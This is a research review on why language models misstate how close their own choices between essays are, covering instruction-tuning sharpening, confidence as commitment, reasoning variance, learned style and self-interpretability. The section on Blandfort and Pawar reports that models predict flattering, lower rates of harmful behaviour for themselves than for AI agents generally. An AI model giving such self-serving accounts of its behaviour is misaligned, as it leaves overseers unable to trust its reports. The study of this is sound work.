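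If a model expressed doubt about one of these stable errors, it would usefully warn readers that the answer may be wrong, but it would also make the answer seem more likely to change than it is. Training that rewards models for matching their confidence to their accuracy could therefore make their hedges a less useful guide to consistency.

In a study of preferences, researchers could reduce both problems by asking directly how often the model would pick the same essay again, and by wording that question in several ways. If the reported frequency changed by 8 points between wordings, it could still distinguish a choice the model makes 60% of the time from one it makes every time. It would be much less useful for distinguishing 90% from 98%, and many of the choices current models make fall in that range or above it.

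## Why might a model misdescribe how close its own choice was?

A model can overstate or understate how close its choice was. It may call a choice close even though it picks essay A 20 times out of 20, or call A "clearly better" even though it picks A only 11 times out of 20.

There are four plausible explanations, and more than one could apply to the same model. Training may have made the model's choices more consistent without changing how it describes them. Its stated strength of preference may reflect how firmly it will stick to an answer rather than how often it would give that answer. The statement may reflect only the reasoning the model wrote this time. It may also be a habit of style that the model learned from text and that has little to do with its choices. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as answering factual questions, so none of these explanations is established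 for preferences.

### Training that sharpens choices

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Suppose this later training multiplies every score gap between A and B by five. For a pair with an original gap of 0.4, the model goes from choosing the higher-scoring option 60% of the time to choosing it 88% of the time. For a pair with an original gap of 1, the rate rises from 73% to 99%. If the model still describes both preferences as it did before, it will rank their strength correctly but understate how consistently it makes each choice.

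Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how much instruction tuning concentrates a model's choices when it has no reason to prefer any option. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and N. Ansari calculated the probability of each number directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model would then stop. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include every answer that begins with a 1, such as "17". The distance from an even spread is

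$$TV=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n)-\frac{1}{N}\right|$$

This is 0 if every number is equally likely. With 30 numbers, it can't exceed 0.967, which a model reaches by always giving the same one. The tuned model was further from an even spread than its base version in all 15 pairs where both gave usable answers. These are six of the pairs, with 30 numbers to choose from:

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favorite, base | Favorite, tuned |
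|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The sampling software wasn't responsible. A common setting that discards unlikely tokens added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

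Tuning also changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs. Sharpening existing preferences alone can't explain this, because multiplying every score gap by the same amount never changes which option is most likely. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 more often than any other number, while the tuned version gave 15 with a probability of 99.3%. If tuning affects choices between essays in the same way, a model could pick A nearly every time without having much of a preference for it. "A toss-up" would then fairly describe how the essays compare, even though it would poorly predict the model's next choice.

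Ansari tested only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and gave two worked examples to the base models but not to the tuned ones. The models chose only among numbers, and Ansari didn't ask them how sure they were. The study therefore supports only the claim that tuning concentrates choices, as Lovering and colleagues also found in their marble task.

This explanation also requires that the model's words don't change to match its sharper choices. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest in *Strangers to Themselves* that they might not, because nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A direct test would have base and tuned versions of the same model judge the same pairs, then compare their labels and choice frequencies. Sharpening could explain words that are too weak, but not words that are too strong, as when a model calls A "clearly better"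 and picks it 11 times out of 20.

### Standing by an answer

Stated confidence may reflect whether a model would commit to the answer it has just given. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a factual question and rated its confidence, before it had been told about the second stage. It was then shown its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would receive it, or to replace it with "I don't know".

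Kumaran used the rating to predict both the later decision and whether the answer was correct. The comparison between them is

$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive value means that confidence is a better guide to what the model will do with its answer than to whether the answer is right. The table gives the median over combinations of model and question set, for confidence stated on a labeled scale and for confidence estimated from token probabilities:

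| Models | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without reasoning | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning first | +0.16 | −0.03 |

Stated confidence could produce a positive gap even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below some cutoff, its ratings will predict its decisions almost by definition. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

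The token probability of a letter-only answer is roughly its choice frequency, so the part of stated confidence left over after accounting for token probability is roughly the part that doesn't track choice frequency. The match is imperfect because Kumaran rescaled the token probabilities and removed only their linear relationship with stated confidence. The leftover part still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer.

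Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after it answered, before it was told it could withdraw the answer. A simple classifier using these activations predicted whether the model would later withdraw the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. With activations from just before the answer, the AUROC for withdrawal was only 0.68, so much of the signal seems to appear once the model has chosen. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly concludes that models assess their confidence while answering, before anyone asks for it, and that this assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities.

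A classifier can't show that the model uses this information, so Kumaran changed the activations directly. Kumaran found a direction in the activations by comparing answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part shared with token probabilities. Shifting the activations toward low confidence along this direction made the model withdraw more answers. Shifting them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withdrew only about 15% of its answers to begin with. Stated confidence and commitment to an answer therefore appear to share an internal cause, at least in this model.

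A model that can see it chose essay A may defend A, even though it would often choose B if it saw only the essays. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33.2% of the time when it couldn't.

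If stated strength follows commitment, "clearly better" should predict whether the model keeps its verdict when the teacher replies "Are you sure?" more accurately than it predicts whether the model gives the same verdict in a new conversation. The teacher could test this by asking "Are you sure?" 20 times and starting a new conversation 20 times for each pair. Kumaran's experiments can't settle this because they used factual questions and never measured how often a model repeated an answer without seeing its earlier one.

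### One line of reasoning out of many

When a reasoning model compares two essays, its verdict depends on the argument it happens to write, and another run may argue for the other essay. When the model calls one essay "clearly better", it may be accurately describing the argument it just wrote, but it has no record of the arguments it wrote in other conversations. It can therefore choose different essays in different runs and sound confident each time.

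If this explanation is right, the model usually overstates how strong its preference is, whereas sharpened choices lead it to understate it. The mismatch should also shrink if the model can see several of its own verdicts before describing how close the choice was.

*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It tested whether a model can describe the full range of answers it might give. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might say that it is 75% sure of Paris, but that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. That description is good only if the model, when asked repeatedly, answers Paris about 75% of the time and Toulouse or Marseille the rest of the time.

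One way to score a model's description of its possible answers is to sample 50 answers from the model, then hide a word in one more. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once from the description and once from the 50 answers. If the description contains the same information as the answers, the predictions should match. In a check on 1,000 questions, this method scored a complete description above one that left out some possibilities 94.2% of the time.

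Even state-of-the-art reasoning models struggled to describe their own answers, but sampling several answers and then summarizing them produced faithful descriptions. This suggests the models mainly lacked information about their other answers, rather than the ability to describe them. These questions were factual. A similar experiment on choices between essays would show the model 20 of its own verdicts and ask how close the choice was.

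Blandfort and Pawar argue more generally that a model's rate of doing something across many situations isn't represented anywhere in the computation that produces a single token. This is only partly true of choice frequency, because the computation behind a letter-only answer does contain the frequency for that exact prompt. But no single computation contains the frequency across both orders of the options, several wordings and every line of reasoning the model could have written.

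A model might still predict that frequency, much as people can guess how they would react to an unfamiliar situation. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a similar task. A model reads an ethical dilemma and gives its probabilities of taking action A or action B. In a separate prompt, it must predict, without working through the dilemma, the probabilities its "future self" will give after reasoning step by step. For the teacher's purposes, researchers should compare the prediction with the verdicts from many complete runs.

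Making a model consider the answers it didn't choose may also help. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that models gave better confidence estimates when they had to spread probability over the possible answers, and that longer instructions didn't explain the gain. But the study scored confidence against correctness, and the benefit may be smaller when a model compares two essays, because a probability for A already implies one for B.

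### Strength words as learned style

People who review essays often soften their verdicts, and a model could learn from their writing when to call one essay "slightly better" than another. It could then use the phrase for two competent essays on the same topic, whether or not its own choice between them was close.

It is hard to detect when a model is only imitating how reviewers describe choices, because the pairs that people describe as close also tend to be the ones on which models are less consistent. Such a model's stated strength of preference could therefore show rank agreement with its consistency. To find out whether its descriptions reflect its own choices, researchers have to compare it with other models.

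Blandfort and Pawar did this for predictions of behavior. They measured how models behaved on nine evaluations. One of these recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then asked models to predict such rates, and measured how well the predictions tracked the differences between subjects or situations:

| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
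|---|---|
| The model's own, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model's, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' average, each about itself | 0.35 |

The last two predictions also came from models that had seen the test questions. Models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behavior, and found a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the others'. More capable models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

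The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that the answers became more flattering. On behaviors where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The study's findings may therefore be less relevant to choices between essays, because admitting that it sometimes prefers essay B doesn't make a model look bad the way admitting that it would lie under pressure does.

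The same controls would work for strength labels. Suppose two models judge two pairs of essays, with these invented results for how often each picks its usual favorite:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 20 out of 20 | 11 out of 20 |
| Pair 2 | 11 out of 20 | 20 out of 20 |

If the labels depend on each model's own consistency, X should use a stronger label for pair 1 and Y should use a stronger one for pair 2. If the labels are only a learned style, both models should tend to use the same label for the same pair. The other three explanations don't predict this agreement. If choices are sharpened, each model's labels could still follow its own order. Commitment and a single line of reasoning both tie the label to something in the model that wrote it.

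The comparison works only on pairs where the models' frequencies differ. If X and Y were both inconsistent on the same pairs, Y's labels would predict X's consistency well even if X knew its own choices perfectly. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior is specific to that model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average of the other models', and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 4% for accuracy on test questions, where models mostly found the same subjects hard, and about 97% for some tests of models acting as agents. A study of strength labels should report this share, because a low one would make the comparison between models uninformative.

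Some models also don't use words for probability consistently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 models converted probabilities into phrases and the phrases back into probabilities. Four of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, did no better than if they had given the same answer every time. The other 15 did better, so their words have at least a fairly stable meaning, but this doesn't show that they choose the words by assessing how consistent their own choices are.

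### Do models have better information than their words convey?

If strength words were only style, models should be unable to describe preferences that no text could have taught them to attribute to themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new, randomly generated preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom chose between options of one kind. "Macbeth", for example, chose between apartments that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth chose the apartment with the higher weighted total.

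The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever including the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked how heavily the models were weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlations between reported and actual weights:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
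|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the models reported weights for decision-makers that weren't in the reporting examples. General knowledge about what people want can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random and the original models' reports barely matched them.

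Training on accurate reports also helped with preferences that the models already had. For 100 new decision-makers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. General knowledge could account for some of this agreement, because models probably have similar ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect. Learning the preferences may have taught the models to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe themselves accurately.

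With accurate weights, a model could work out how close a choice is. If $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two apartments' values on it, the margin is

$$M=\sum_i w_i(a_i-b_i)$$

Suppose a model gives natural light a weight of 60 and quiet a weight of 50, and apartment A leads by 0.5 on light but trails by 0.5 on quiet. The margin is 30 − 25 = 5, so A is slightly better. If the model reported a weight of 45 for light instead of 60, the margin would be −2.5 and B would appear better. Small errors in the weights matter most when the choice is close, and a correlation of 0.54 is low enough to allow large errors.

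The experiment doesn't test whether a model can report its choice frequency. The invented decision-makers always chose the apartment with the higher total, however small the difference, and the models ran at temperature zero. A model could accurately report how much weight it gives each feature of an apartment and still be unable to report how often it would reverse a close choice.

Shaik and colleagues come closer, because they predicted actual reversals from a judge's activations. Their classifiers, trained on JudgeBench, also predicted which of 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons would reverse when the responses swapped places, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85 and no further adjustment. The judges' first verdicts were less accurate on the JudgeBench pairs that reversed, matching the answer key on 47% to 51% of them, compared with 60% to 69% of the pairs that didn't.

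The judges' stated confidence conveyed little of this, but they gave it before the researchers recorded the activations, so some of the information may not have been there yet. Kumaran's finding that much of the commitment signal appears only after an answer suggests the same. It would be fairer to ask the judges how strong their preference is after they give the verdict.

A model's description of its choice may omit information that its activations contain. In Gemma 4, the activations after the answer predicted commitment better than the two kinds of stated confidence and the token probabilities combined, by about 0.12 in AUROC. Shaik and colleagues caution that a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier finds. The information could be present without affecting how the model selects words such as "slightly".

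Training might connect a model's stated confidence to how consistently it answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state a confidence that reflected the results of repeated sampling. The planned version failed. It used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and the model had little chance to learn when to state low confidence.

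A second attempt, which the study calls exploratory, used all 2,000 questions. The model's stated confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a test it hadn't trained on, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.62. But the model gave only two values, 5% and 95%, possibly because its sampled answers were either all correct or all incorrect on 84.6% of the training questions. Preferences would pose the same problem. If a model makes the same choice every time on most pairs, training it on random pairs would mostly teach it to answer "clearly better", so the training set would need many close pairs.

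Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they used to act. A developer who trained a model to report its choice frequencies would have to measure those frequencies again afterwards, and might need several rounds of training before the reports matched the model's current choices.
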